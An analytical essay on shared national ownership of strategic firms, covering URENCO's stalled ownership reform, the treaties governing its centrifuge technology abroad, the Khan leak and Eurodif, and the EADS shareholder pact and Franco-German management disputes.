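The bill that the Dutch cabinet sent to the Council of State in December 2014 would have placed all of URENCO's tradable shares in a new Dutch holding company regulated by statute. Kamp explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016), a February progress report, that Britain and Germany would each receive a special share, in effect a golden share, with powers to protect the public interest.

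The shareholders agreed on the outline in 2015, but the German government asked for more time. A commission was studying the costs of dismantling Germany's nuclear plants, and the government wanted a company structure that could accommodate the commission's findings. The three governments agreed in the summer of 2016, with Germany's condition that the new structure rule out a stock-market listing.

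The German government opposed a stock market listing because anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and it was unsure whether German law would let it vet, suspend and remove shareholders. The British and Dutch governments would have accepted a listing under certain conditions. E.ON and RWE wanted to keep the option for commercial reasons. Dijsselbloem had made a similar case in 2013, when he proposed preparing a private sale and a listing side by side so that competition would push up the price.

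| | Stake in URENCO | Vote on the Joint Committee | Position on selling | Position on a listing in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One third | Yes | Wanted to sell | Acceptable with conditions |
| Netherlands | One third | Yes | Willing once safeguards existed | Acceptable with conditions |
| German government | None | Yes | No shares to sell | Opposed |
| E.ON and RWE | One third between them | No | Wanted to sell | Wanted the option |

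On 13 October 2016 the utilities wrote to Kamp that they could not accept the bill, mainly because it left out a stock market listing. At the end of the month he told parliament in another *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016) that he could not submit it. The new structure needed the support of every shareholder, so the governments could not proceed without the utilities. In June 2017 Kamp announced in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2017) that he would publish the abandoned bill and saw no prospect of submitting it unchanged.

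The result was a deadlock, because the German government could block any structure that allowed a listing and the utilities could block any that excluded one. All the owners had been prepared to sell on some terms, but none of them left. When the Socialist Party complained that a private party had blocked a change to a treaty, Kamp answered that the treaties would have stayed as they were and that the utilities had blocked only a change to the company. He was legally correct, but the change to the company would have made the governments' new powers effective.

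The press continued to report possible buyers. Kamp said in August 2017 that several parties had shown interest but it was hard to tell how serious they were. Nuclear Engineering International described a Nikkei Asian Review report that a Japanese state bank and Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, would bid for at least half of URENCO, partly to keep Russian or Chinese buyers from acquiring it. URENCO denied that it was discussing a sale with the Japanese government.

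### Rising demand and a possible German buyer

URENCO's owners now seem to have more reason to keep it. The United States has banned Russian uranium and the European Union has proposed measures to reduce its reliance on it, which sends more customers to Western suppliers. URENCO put the average market price of enrichment at $200 per SWU at the end of 2025, and it expects better margins as older, lower-priced contracts expire. It is adding 2.5 million SWU of annual capacity at Almelo, Gronau and its American plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). That is about 15% of its present capacity.

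The expansion and the owners' dividends draw on the same cash. Murphy and Jelasko (2026), in *Tear Sheet*, a credit report for S&P, expect investment to push URENCO's free cash flow to about minus €150 million in 2026. Paying €300 million in dividends as well would bring the shortfall to around €450 million. URENCO had €1.3 billion in cash and short-term deposits at the end of 2025, so it can afford this for a while. After that, it would have to borrow, cut the dividend or persuade all the shareholders to put in new capital.

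The British government is also co-funding a new plant at Capenhurst, separately from its shareholding, to make HALEU, which some advanced reactors need. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* gives a construction start of 2028, first production in the early 2030s and an output of up to 27 tonnes a year. The funding gives Britain a strategically useful plant on its own territory but has not changed the equal three-way split of URENCO's ownership.

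This spending, together with the British request for help with military reactor fuel, makes it harder to argue that the shareholding serves no policy objective. Berendsen did not mention any British plan to sell when setting out URENCO's ownership for the Dutch parliament in June 2026. Murphy and Jelasko also assume no change of ownership in their rating. E.ON, by contrast, describes its stake as one of several non-core holdings, which suggests that it might still welcome an offer.

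That offer may come from the German government, which reportedly wants to buy the utilities' third. The German state would then own shares in URENCO for the first time, and the three treaty governments would hold all the shares. Britain and the Netherlands would still have to approve the change on the Joint Committee, but they would not need to vet an unknown investor or devise new safeguards for a listed company. The private veto that stopped the 2016 reform would also disappear. The utilities might have to accept a lower price than they once hoped for, because they would be selling a minority stake without the premium that Dijsselbloem expected from a joint sale.

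## Letting other states use the technology without owning it

The United States and France have gained the use of URENCO's centrifuges without owning a stake in the company. URENCO has a plant in the United States, and a French company owns half of the firm that makes the centrifuges. Under the Treaty of Almelo, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands must all approve any transfer of the technology. They set the terms for the United States and France in treaties signed in Washington, Cardiff and Paris, all of which treat the right to run the centrifuges separately from the right to see how they work.

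### The Treaty of Washington: a plant on American soil

The three governments and the United States signed the first of these agreements on 24 July 1992. It let URENCO and American partners build one enrichment plant, which now stands in Eunice, New Mexico. According to Garvey's memorandum for Congress, *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (2012), the United States concluded it as an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's approval. Germany passed a law on the agreement, the *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (1994).

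This treaty allows centrifuge technology into the United States only for building and running the plant. The American government may not use what it learns for any other purpose without the written consent of the three governments, so it cannot copy the machines for its own programme. It may pass the technology on only to the other parties.

Some American officials do see classified material, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license the plant. Secret documents go to the commission first. It gives them an American security grading, which it may not lower without the consent of the Tripartite Agency, a body that acts for the security authorities of the three European countries. Access requires authorisation from the commission or from one of those authorities.

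The United States did not get a seat on the Joint Committee, and the treaty created no new committee. The two agencies consult on security, and the governments consult on what the treaty means. Garvey mentions no arbitration procedure for the Washington agreement, although a separate nuclear agreement between the United States and Euratom has one.

### The Treaty of Cardiff: a shared manufacturer

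France already enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps the gas through porous barriers and uses far more electricity than centrifuges do. According to *Agreement Reached On Eurodif Uranium Enrichment Plant* (Dalton, 2010), the French nuclear company Areva and the electricity company EDF agreed to wind down the diffusion plant by the end of 2012, and the deal guaranteed EDF another 2,000 megawatts for its customers after that date.

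To replace the plant, Areva bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the firm that develops and makes URENCO's centrifuges, and URENCO kept the other half. The four governments signed a treaty in Cardiff on 12 July 2005 to supervise ETC (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag tussen de Regeringen van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland*, 2005). It came into force on 1 July 2006 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007).

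URENCO and Areva still compete to sell enrichment, so each needed protection against the other. Either firm can order as many centrifuges from ETC as it certifies it needs. The governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

Buying half of ETC did not entitle Areva to see the designs. Under Article VII, the governments must ensure that no shareholder gains access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The rule also applies to URENCO. To see anything graded confidential or above, a person needs a security clearance, a reason to know the information and the nationality of one of the four countries. Only the Quadripartite Committee can waive the nationality requirement.

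That committee is modelled on the Joint Committee, with France as a fourth member, and has largely the same powers over ETC as the Joint Committee has over URENCO. France therefore gained a veto over further transfers of the technology, but it has no vote on URENCO's other business.

The French government also accepted limits on its own plants. They may not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and a side letter restricts them to uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. The text does not ban every military use and appears to allow low-enriched fuel for naval reactors. International inspectors must be able to check the plants.

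The Cardiff treaty is harder to leave than the Treaty of Almelo, which has allowed withdrawal on a year's notice since 1981. The Cardiff treaty runs for 30 years and then renews automatically for ten years at a time. A government can withdraw only at a renewal, so the earliest exit is in July 2036, unless all four governments agree to end the treaty sooner. Even then, the rules on secrecy and peaceful use continue until the governments agree on replacements.

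### The Treaty of Paris: who may read the plant's data

The Washington treaty did not cover Eagle Rock, a plant that Areva planned in Idaho but never built. The United States and the four European governments therefore signed a further agreement in Paris on 24 February 2011. It covers any American plant, other than the one at Eunice, that uses ETC's machines and belongs to URENCO or Areva.

The treaty is still a useful, detailed account of how to share a plant without sharing new secrets. American law treats much of the data that an enrichment plant generates as Restricted Data, a special class of nuclear secret, even when the machines are European. Without an exception, URENCO might have been unable to read the results from its own centrifuges. The annex, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), allows data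 to leave if the European companies would learn nothing new from them.

First, the European side uses experience at other plants to write a Technology Guide, which lists the classified data it expects the plant to produce, including the normal range of performance, the extremes and the known kinds of failure. The American government must accept the guide. An American citizen who works for the plant and has Nuclear Regulatory Commission approval then checks outgoing data against it.

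Suppose, using invented figures, that a guide lists a certain fault as occurring in one to five of every thousand machines each year. If the plant records three, the reviewer can release the number, but if it records nine, the number goes to the American government, which consults the Europeans without revealing it. The Europeans can try to show that they have seen such a rate before, and if they cannot, the United States withholds the data. The commission also audits a broad random sample of released data, usually once a year.

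The annex restricts access even within ETC. French nationals at ETC may not see data that would be new to Areva, and British, German and Dutch nationals may not see data that would be new to URENCO.

| | Washington, 1992 | Cardiff, 2005 | Paris, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | United States | France | United States, with France now among the suppliers |
| What it covers | URENCO's plant at Eunice | ETC, and French plants using its machines | Any other American plant of URENCO or Areva using ETC's machines |
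| Permitted use | Peaceful and non-explosive only | In French plants, enrichment below 20%, and no weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Peaceful and non-explosive only |
| Oversight | Tripartite Agency and American regulator consult | Quadripartite Committee decides unanimously | Quadripartite Agency and American regulator consult |
| Passing on the technology | Only to the parties | Outside the four countries, only if the committee agrees | Only back to the supplying side, either France or the three Almelo states |

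### The life of a machine inside a black box

In a black-box arrangement, the operator runs centrifuges that it is not allowed to open. The treaties set the rules on access and leave the practical steps to contracts and security manuals, but the usual sequence of those steps is well known.

ETC makes the parts in its European factories, using security-cleared staff. It ships them to an assembly building at the customer's site, where its own employees put the machines together inside a restricted area. They then install the closed machines in cascades, connect them to the pipes and test them before handing over the plant.

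The operator then feeds in uranium hexafluoride, collects the enriched product, and controls the power and cooling. It learns how well the machines perform but not how they achieve that performance. Some performance figures are secret because an expert could infer parts of the design from them.

Centrifuges need very little maintenance, so it offers few chances to look inside them. They run continuously for decades, and a cascade can tolerate the loss of a few machines. Operators generally isolate a failed centrifuge and leave it in place. If someone has to examine it, the manufacturer's cleared staff do so, because a broken machine can reveal as much as a working one. The Paris annex mentions "information contained in failed centrifuges".

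Retired machines also need guarding until someone destroys their sensitive parts or returns them to a permitted country. So the Paris treaty's rules on peaceful use, transfers and secrecy still apply after the treaty ends, as long as any of the equipment remains in the United States, unless the governments agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear purposes.

These measures keep the design from an honest operator, but they would not stop a host government that was willing to break its word, seize the plant and open a centrifuge. The arrangement has not been tested this way in France or the United States. Both are allies of the three governments and had little to gain by cheating, because they already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology.

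### Does "peaceful" exclude making tritium?

The Washington treaty's limits on use caused a long argument over the tritium that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) makes for American warheads. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the United States has to keep making more. TVA makes it by placing rods containing lithium in a reactor at one of its power stations. Neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium while the reactor generates electricity as usual.

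URENCO's American subsidiary signed contracts in 2006 and 2010 to supply TVA with enriched uranium. Whether that uranium could fuel the reactor making tritium depended on Article III of the treaty. The article requires that special nuclear material made with URENCO's technology, including enriched uranium, "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The same restriction applies to special nuclear material made by using that material, such as the plutonium that forms in reactor fuel. Tritium is not special nuclear material under the treaty's definition.

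The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, described two readings of the treaty in *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014). Under the narrow reading, the treaty bans using the uranium in a bomb or to make plutonium for one, but does not address tritium. Under the broad reading, it bans any military use of the uranium, including as fuel for making tritium.

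Supporters of the narrow reading can point to the clause about second-generation material. As Garvey explains, lawyers normally assume that every clause in a treaty has a purpose. If the first clause already covered every later military use, however indirect, the drafters would not have needed the second. The broad reading could also lead to odd results, such as barring URENCO's uranium from any power station that supplied electricity to a military base.

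The second clause has a purpose on either reading, which weakens the argument that it is redundant. If a power company burned the uranium for wholly peaceful purposes and someone else later extracted plutonium from the spent fuel for a weapon, the clause would still cover that plutonium.

Garvey points out that the treaty requires the material to be used *only* for peaceful purposes. The reactor mainly produces electricity, but that does not settle the matter, because a reactor that deliberately makes a weapons ingredient has a second purpose.

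The United States had already accepted clearer wording in a 1999 agreement with Australia. It agreed not to use material from an Australian laser enrichment process "for any military purpose", and the agreement defines material to include by-products such as tritium. Yet the 2011 Paris treaty repeated the ambiguous 1992 formula almost word for word, years after URENCO had raised the question with its own governments.

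URENCO took the narrow view. The account of the 2005 Joint Committee decision, which the German government would not confirm, comes from URENCO itself, as reported by GAO. According to a company legal memorandum, URENCO's managers told the committee in July 2005 that the company could supply any of TVA's reactors. The committee reportedly confirmed that the treaty restricts special nuclear material to peaceful purposes, but placed no limits on the contract and drew no distinction between reactors. Even if this account is accurate, the committee may have let the contract pass without endorsing URENCO's legal reasoning.

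The American government took the stricter view, although the looser one would have given it more fuel. The Department of Energy allowed TVA to make tritium only with "unobligated" uranium, which no foreign government has the right to restrict to peaceful use. State Department officials told GAO that a private company's opinion carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments. They also feared that other countries would adopt the looser interpretation and make tritium for weapons with material the United States had supplied for peaceful use.

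This policy became expensive. The last American plant able to produce unobligated uranium stopped enriching in May 2013, leaving URENCO's as the only commercial enrichment plant in the country. The department was considering whether to pay for a replacement plant with American centrifuges, which GAO thought could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to operate. GAO recommended that the government review its policy and either reaffirm it or study other sources. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

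Congress put the distinction into law in 2015. *Sec. 2542* of the U.S. Code requires a plan for obtaining "unencumbered" uranium, including possible policy changes if supplies run short. The government then looked to stretch its stocks by diluting highly enriched uranium and preserving existing supplies, and expected to have enough until about 2038 to 2041, according to GAO's *NNSA Should Clarify Long-Term Uranium Enrichment Mission Needs* (2018). A later GAO report still describes the general rule that uranium for national security must be produced with American technology and carry no foreign restrictions.

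The restriction held, without any public ruling from the Joint Committee, because the United States had its own restrictions to protect. A host without similar interests might have accepted URENCO's reading, and the treaty gave the three governments little recourse beyond consultation if they objected.

### What A. Q. Khan took

The most serious leak came from inside the partnership, decades before ETC existed. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO. His job brought him into contact with Dutch centrifuge work. In late 1974 he also spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German documents on a more advanced centrifuge.

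A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and reported him. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December. He took design information and knowledge of European component suppliers, which helped Pakistan buy parts it could not yet make. A Dutch government inquiry concluded that Pakistan had probably obtained essential centrifuge know-how through him. Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for weapons, and Khan's network later sold it abroad.

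A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons.

Joint ownership made the loss worse in one respect, because it brought German designs to the Netherlands, where Khan could read them. The partners were comparing and combining their work, and a purely Dutch programme would not have had those documents. Security was still left to each country, so the safety of Germany's designs depended on how well a Dutch subcontractor's staff were vetted.

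A national programme could still have leaked. Khan got access to the Dutch designs through an ordinary job at a contractor. Pakistan's first centrifuges drew on Dutch work, and its later ones drew on the German machine. Iraq obtained URENCO technology in the late 1980s from former employees of a German contractor. Neither Khan nor Iraq needed help from a shareholder or a government representative. It seems likely that a Dutch national programme with the same vetting would have lost its own designs, and that the partnership led to the loss of the German ones too.

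The later rules address part of this weakness. Under the Cardiff treaty, a cleared person needs a specific reason to see a document, and the country where a leak occurs must tell the others what its investigation found and what it has done to prevent another leak. But each government still vets the people who work on its territory.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif, a French-led company founded in 1973, served several countries from its diffusion plant at Tricastin. France supplied the technology and kept it secret from its partners. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% interest to try to secure a supply of enriched uranium.

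Iran held this interest indirectly, through Sofidif, a holding company that it shared with the French state nuclear group. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's economic interest in Eurodif was 10%. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards building the plant. In return it expected a share of the profits and the right to buy a tenth of the output, but it received no diffusion technology and had no power to direct the plant.

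After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded its loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. When Iran later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it, arguing that the supply contract had lapsed. The dispute went through courts and arbitration until the two countries settled in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its indirect shares but received no uranium.

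The shares and the loan therefore kept their financial value through a revolution and a long diplomatic dispute. The right to uranium lost its value because it depended on a contract that Iran had stopped honouring and on the consent of France, which hosted the plant and could withhold the fuel without expropriating anyone.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They leave out Iran's own cancellation, and the country may have wanted its own plants anyway. In 1987, while the dispute continued, Iran obtained centrifuge designs from Khan's network that were based on technology he had taken from URENCO.

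## Pooled votes and national proxies: the EADS pact of 2000 to 2013

EADS had no treaty like the one that protects the vetoes of URENCO's governments. Its founders relied instead on a shareholder pact, the Participation Agreement, under which a single Dutch company cast all their votes. The pact replaced a looser arrangement in which each country's firm kept its own factories.

### Airbus Industrie, the consortium before the company

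French and German firms agreed in May 1969 to build a 250-seat airliner together. In December 1970 they registered Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French form of partnership. The members of a GIE keep their own plants and staff, share liability for its debts and pay the tax on its profits themselves. Ian Massey, Airbus's financial controller, said in an interview that he thought the form had suited the project because it allowed "no dominant partner" (Kingsley-Jones, *After 30 years, Airbus is ready for its new life*).

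The French and German partners each began with half of Airbus. Spain's CASA took 4.2% in 1971 and British Aerospace took 20% in 1979, which left the two founders with 37.9% each. A company's share of the work did not always match its ownership stake. The British government pulled out in April 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, a British company, made the wings as a private venture. It had about a fifth of the production work for years before any British firm owned a share.

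Each partner part-owned the consortium and also supplied it with sections of the aircraft, so it had little reason to reveal what those sections really cost. Massey complained that Airbus could not see the real costs or the profit on each product. When Boeing threatened a price war in the mid-1990s, he told the partners, "I don't care what your costs are, but cut them by 25%." The board also had to decide unanimously, so CASA could hold up a decision as easily as a partner nine times its size. Massey thought the unanimity rule made major decisions slower and worse.

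The partners tried to turn the consortium into an ordinary company in 1996 and 1997, but the attempt had failed by 1998. They disagreed about what each partner's part of the business was worth. The French partner also feared losing influence if British Aerospace and the German partner went ahead with a merger they were then discussing.

The merger that created EADS in 2000 ended this impasse by reducing four negotiating parties to two. EADS and BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, contributed their Airbus assets to a new Airbus company, of which EADS took 80% and BAE 20%. The European Commission (2000) approved the plan that October. Massey said Airbus could not have undertaken the $11 billion A380, its giant airliner, under the old structure. BAE sold its 20% to EADS in 2006.

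Airbus now had one management, but France, Germany and Spain still wanted influence over it. They bargained for that influence among the shareholders of EADS, Airbus's parent company.

### Three national stakes, one voter

EADS's *Business, Legal and Corporate Responsibility 2005* (2006) describes how the French, German and Spanish stakes were held. The French stake belonged to Sogeade, a partnership owned equally by Sogepa, the French state's holding company, and Lagardère, a private media and defence group. The carmaker DaimlerChrysler (Daimler from 2007) held the German stake through DASA, its aerospace subsidiary, and related companies. Spain held its stake through SEPI.

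Sogeade, Daimler and SEPI formed a partnership under Dutch law and pledged their shares to its manager, EADS Participations B.V. They still owned the shares, but only EADS Participations could vote them or speak for them at shareholders' meetings. The Dutch register therefore listed it as holding votes but no shares.

At the end of 2005, Sogeade and Daimler each owned 244,447,704 EADS shares. The French state owned half of Sogeade, which gave it an economic interest of just under 15%, half of Daimler's.

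| Share of EADS votes | End of 2005 | End of 2006 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bloc (Sogeade) | 30.29% | 30.27% | 22.45% |
| German bloc (Daimler) | 30.29% | 22.71% | 22.45% |
| Spain (SEPI) | 5.53% | 5.54% | 5.47% |
| Pool | 66.11% | 58.52% | 50.37% |

The blocs held unequal stakes at the end of 2006 because their private members sold on different schedules. Daimler and Lagardère had each agreed that April to sell shares equal to 7.5% of EADS. Daimler's shares left the pool at once, while Lagardère delivered its shares in stages until 2009. The two sides still had equal control during those years because each named the same number of directors at EADS Participations.

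The pool also protected the founders against outsiders. In 2006 a Russian state-owned bank, Vneshtorgbank, bought about 5% of EADS, according to EADS (2010). The bank could not outvote the pool, which held more than ten times as many shares. If an investor Daimler or Sogeade objected to reached a holding equal to 12.5% of the pooled shares, or about 7% of the company at the time, the pact required every member to use its influence to stop that investor from gaining more power.

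Spain supplied votes to the pool but had little control over them. SEPI's right to name a director of EADS Participations lapsed in July 2003, and Daimler and Sogeade proposed the Spaniard who joined the board in 2005. The European Commission's *Merger Procedure Article 6(1)(b) Decision* (2007), a ruling on a different transaction, lists DaimlerChrysler, the French state and Lagardère as the controllers of EADS, but not Spain.

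### Six votes out of nine

In 2005 the board of EADS Participations had nine members. Daimler named four, Sogeade named four, and the ninth was a Spaniard. Any decision needed six votes, and certain matters also needed the prior agreement of both Daimler and Sogeade.

With a simple majority of five, the Spanish director would have decided the vote whenever the French and Germans disagreed. Under the six-vote rule, one bloc and the Spanish director had only five votes between them, so they needed at least one director from the other bloc.

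The French state had a further veto inside Sogeade. Sogeade's manager, a company called Sogeade Gérance, had a board of eight, with four directors named by Lagardère and four by Sogepa. It decided most things by simple majority but needed six votes for these reserved matters:

- buying or selling shares or assets worth more than €500 million;
- strategic alliances and agreements on industrial or financial cooperation;
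- issuing more than €500 million of new EADS shares without first offering them to existing shareholders;
- selling or pledging the ballistic missile business or the controlling stakes in certain related firms, which a separate agreement with the French state also covered.

Suppose EADS wants to buy a radar maker for €600 million, and only the French state objects. At Sogeade Gérance, Lagardère's four directors vote yes and Sogepa's four vote no, so the proposal falls two votes short. Sogeade's four directors at EADS Participations must then vote against the purchase, even though Lagardère supports it. That leaves only five votes in favour, from Daimler's four directors and the Spanish director, so the purchase fails.

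The French state, with an economic interest of about 15%, could therefore stop the deal. The duty to vote against a proposal applied only when Sogepa's directors had caused the proposal to fail, so it gave Lagardère no matching veto. The German government had no shares in the pool and named nobody to either board, so it had to persuade Daimler if it opposed a purchase.

The owners changed some of these rules in 2007, when they also simplified EADS's management after quarrels over posts and factories. EADS's *Business, Legal and Corporate Responsibility 2007* (2007) shows that decisions at EADS Participations now needed four votes, on what must have been a smaller board. Sogeade Gérance also had to discuss more subjects in advance, including the choice of EADS's chair and chief executive and of the head of Airbus. It needed six of its eight votes to adopt a position on them, but that position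 did not bind Sogeade's directors higher up. The French state thus gained a formal occasion to argue about these appointments, but no new veto over them.

### Every exit led towards France

Under the pact, if Sogepa, the French state's holding company, used its veto on anything except missiles and a deadlock resulted, Daimler had a put option. It could make Sogeade buy all of Daimler's EADS shares at an average market price. Lagardère could insist that Sogepa buy them instead. At the price Daimler obtained in 2007, a 22.5% stake was worth about €4.5 billion, so the French government had good reason to settle a dispute before it reached deadlock.

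The put option did little to reassure the German government, because using it would have transferred the whole German stake to the French side. The option also covered all the shares or none, so Daimler could not use it to sell part of its holding.

The other ways out had a similar drawback. From July 2003 any member could sell on the market, but when Daimler sold pooled shares, Sogeade could buy them first or sell some of its own in proportion. If another company took over Daimler, Sogeade could demand that Daimler's EADS shares go up for sale, and could then match any outside offer. If Daimler became insolvent or seriously broke the agreement, Sogeade could buy it out.

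A separate agreement of October 1999 limited the French state to 15% of EADS, but shares bought under the pact did not count towards that 15%. The limit would therefore not have stopped the state from buying Daimler's shares.

The pact would also end if either of the two main partners sold its stake down below 10% of EADS, or to 5% if the two stakes were within five percentage points of each other. With Sogeade at 22.5%, for example, the pact would have ended once Daimler fell below 10%. If both had sold down together, it could have continued until one of them reached 5%.

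### February 2007: selling the shares and keeping the votes

By 2007 Daimler wanted to sell again. It was raising cash to reorganise Chrysler, according to domain-b's *DaimlerChrysler sells part stake in EADS for $1.95 billion* (2007), and the A380 was badly delayed. Daimler spent months talking to the French, German and Spanish sides about how to cut its stake without upsetting the national balance.

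An ordinary sale of 7.5% would not have ended the pact. Daimler would still have had 15% and named as many directors as Sogeade. But the French side was heading for 22.5%, and the imbalance of 2006, which was due to disappear as Lagardère sold, would have become permanent. Sogeade might have bought the shares itself, giving it twice Daimler's stake. Daimler's stake would also have been only about five percentage points above the level at which the pact dissolved.

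The pool would also have lost its majority, with about 43% of the votes (22.5% from France, 15% from Germany and 5.5% from Spain). That is usually enough to win a vote at a listed company, where many small shareholders do not vote, but it is less secure than the 50.5% the pool would have if Daimler kept voting the shares it sold.

Daimler and the German government therefore separated voting rights from economic ownership. Associated Press' *DaimlerChrysler Unloads Part Of Airbus Stake* reports that Daimler put its entire 22.5% into a new company and that 15 private and state-owned investors paid €1.5 billion for a third of it. This reduced Daimler's economic interest by 7.5 percentage points, to 15%. The investors, later known as the Dedalus consortium, had no voting rights, and Daimler continued to direct all 22.5% of the votes through the pact.

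In return, the investors received a preference dividend of 175% of the normal rate. If EADS paid €120 million on the whole block, Daimler would receive €80 million and the investors €40 million at the normal rate. With the preference, the investors would receive €70 million and Daimler €50 million. This assumes the extra came out of Daimler's part, which is likely because EADS paid the same dividend on every share. On those terms, Daimler directed all the block's votes and bore two thirds of the changes in its value, but collected only about 42% of its dividends.

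The investors put €1.5 billion into shares they could not vote and, as FlightGlobal reported, could resell only under strict conditions. Daimler could dissolve the arrangement from July 2010 by giving them either EADS shares or cash. If it chose shares, the German state and Sogeade could each buy them to preserve the balance.

France gave up the chance to become the larger partner and accepted a German counterpart whose voting power was one and a half times its economic interest. The German government had to recruit the investors, several of them state-owned banks, and gained no seat in the pact. But it kept a strong German shareholder while Airbus was planning a restructuring that threatened jobs at its German plants, which employed 29,000 people. A government spokesman said the agreement strengthened Germany's position in those negotiations.

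### Why Germany relied on a carmaker

The difference between the two countries began well before EADS. France had long owned Aerospatiale, its main aircraft maker, and kept a stake when it part-privatised the firm in 1999 by merging it with Lagardère's Matra. German governments had subsidised aerospace but preferred private owners. In 1989 the government overrode its competition authority to let Daimler-Benz buy Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, the largest German aircraft maker, partly to shift the risks of Airbus from taxpayers to an industrial group.

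The German side carried this preference into EADS. The French state was not a party to the Participation Agreement and acted through Sogepa. Besides the 15% limit, it had to promise Daimler not to hold EADS shares directly, apart from a small number awaiting distribution or sale.

This suited Germany while Daimler wanted to be an aerospace company. The government spent nothing on shares, and a large industrial firm with its own money at risk monitored the management. But Daimler answered to its own shareholders, and the pact gave the German government no right to keep it in EADS or to choose its successor. France had partly protected itself against the same risk. If control of Lagardère changed hands, Sogepa could name a private buyer for Lagardère's half of Sogeade, subject to Daimler's approval. If Lagardère sold its stake, the state would still have its own 15%.

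Germany would keep its vote on URENCO's Joint Committee even if E.ON and RWE left the company, because the treaty gives that vote to the government. At EADS, however, Germany's share of control consisted of Daimler's shares and the rights attached to them.

The 2007 deal postponed the question of who would own the shares in the long term. An unnamed source in DW's *EADS Deal Reached* (2007) called it "an interim solution" and "no more than a loan", and expected the banks to sell the shares back to Daimler within a few years. Simensen and Wiesmann (2007) reported in the Financial Times that the deal would give the government more time to find a lasting owner. By 2010 there was still no such owner. That March, Daimler and the investors met at the Federal Chancellery in Berlin and agreed to continue without any changes, according to a company statement carried by The Auto Channel (2010).

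In November 2011 the German government accepted that it would have to buy shares itself. Daimler (2011) announced that the state bank KfW would take over another 7.5% of EADS in 2012 and join the pact. Daimler would keep 15% of the votes and lead the German side on industrial matters. Its economic interest would have dropped to 7.5%, so each of its remaining shares would in effect have carried two votes. Daimler's voting power would have become even less tied to its economic interest while it was trying to leave its role as Germany's proxy.

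The owners never completed that plan. In December 2012, after merger talks between EADS and BAE Systems failed, they agreed to replace the pact with a more limited agreement among the three governments. City A.M.'s *Shareholders clinch deal on EADS structure* noted that Berlin would get a direct stake for the first time. Daimler sold 7.5% that month, and KfW bought some of the shares. KfW also offered to buy out the private members of Dedalus and two of its regional public investors, according to Eurasia Review's *Daimler Sells 7.5 Percent Of EADS Shares As Planned*.

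The new agreement was signed on 2 April 2013. By then the German state had acquired a further 7.39%, bringing its holding to 10.15%, according to De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek (2013), the law firm that advised it. Lagardère sold its entire stake for €2.28 billion, and Daimler sold its last 7.5% the same month.

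## Franco-German balancing disputes and what they cost

The French and German owners of EADS split its top posts equally, as they did its votes. From 2000 the company had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair. Over the next twelve years the two sides fought over who should hold these posts, which factories should shrink and which companies EADS could merge with. Meanwhile its largest project, the A380 airliner, fell about two years behind schedule. Balancing French and German interests contributed to the delay, as critics said, but the way Airbus divided work among its factories, a practice older than EADS, contributed more.

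### Two of everyone

The pairing extended well below top management. *Die Europäisierung des EADS-Konzerns*, a study by Behrens and Clouet (2009) for the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports that when a German got a management post, the company had to create a similar one for a French manager. Each director reported to a superior of the other nationality. The system duplicated jobs and slowed communication, and people suspected that nationality had counted for more than competence in every appointment. Behrens and Clouet call the extra costs considerable but give no figure.

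Daimler and Sogeade, the French holding partnership, each chose five of the EADS board's eleven members, and the remaining member was Spanish. Decisions needed seven votes, so either bloc could veto them. In a French Senate report, *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, Le Grand and Ries (2007) found that the two chief executives had less power than the chairmen above them and the heads of the subsidiaries below them. Arnaud Lagardère, the French co-chairman, told the senators that he was not satisfied with this arrangement.

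These weaknesses were easy to miss in the early years. As FlightGlobal later pointed out, a strong dollar was boosting Airbus's revenue and Boeing was struggling with the Sonic Cruiser, a fast airliner it eventually abandoned.

### The succession fights of 2005 and 2006

In 2005 Noël Forgeard, the head of Airbus, was about to replace Philippe Camus as EADS's French co-chief executive. He wanted to keep control of Airbus, while the German side wanted a German to run it. The Economist (2005) reported in June that the board had met twice in two weeks without settling the top posts.

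The two sides reached a deal later that month. Forgeard and Thomas Enders became co-chief executives, and Gustav Humbert became the first German to run Airbus. According to a 2008 American diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the deal followed a rule that the head of Airbus answered to the co-chief executive of the other nationality. Forgeard therefore still supervised Airbus through Humbert.

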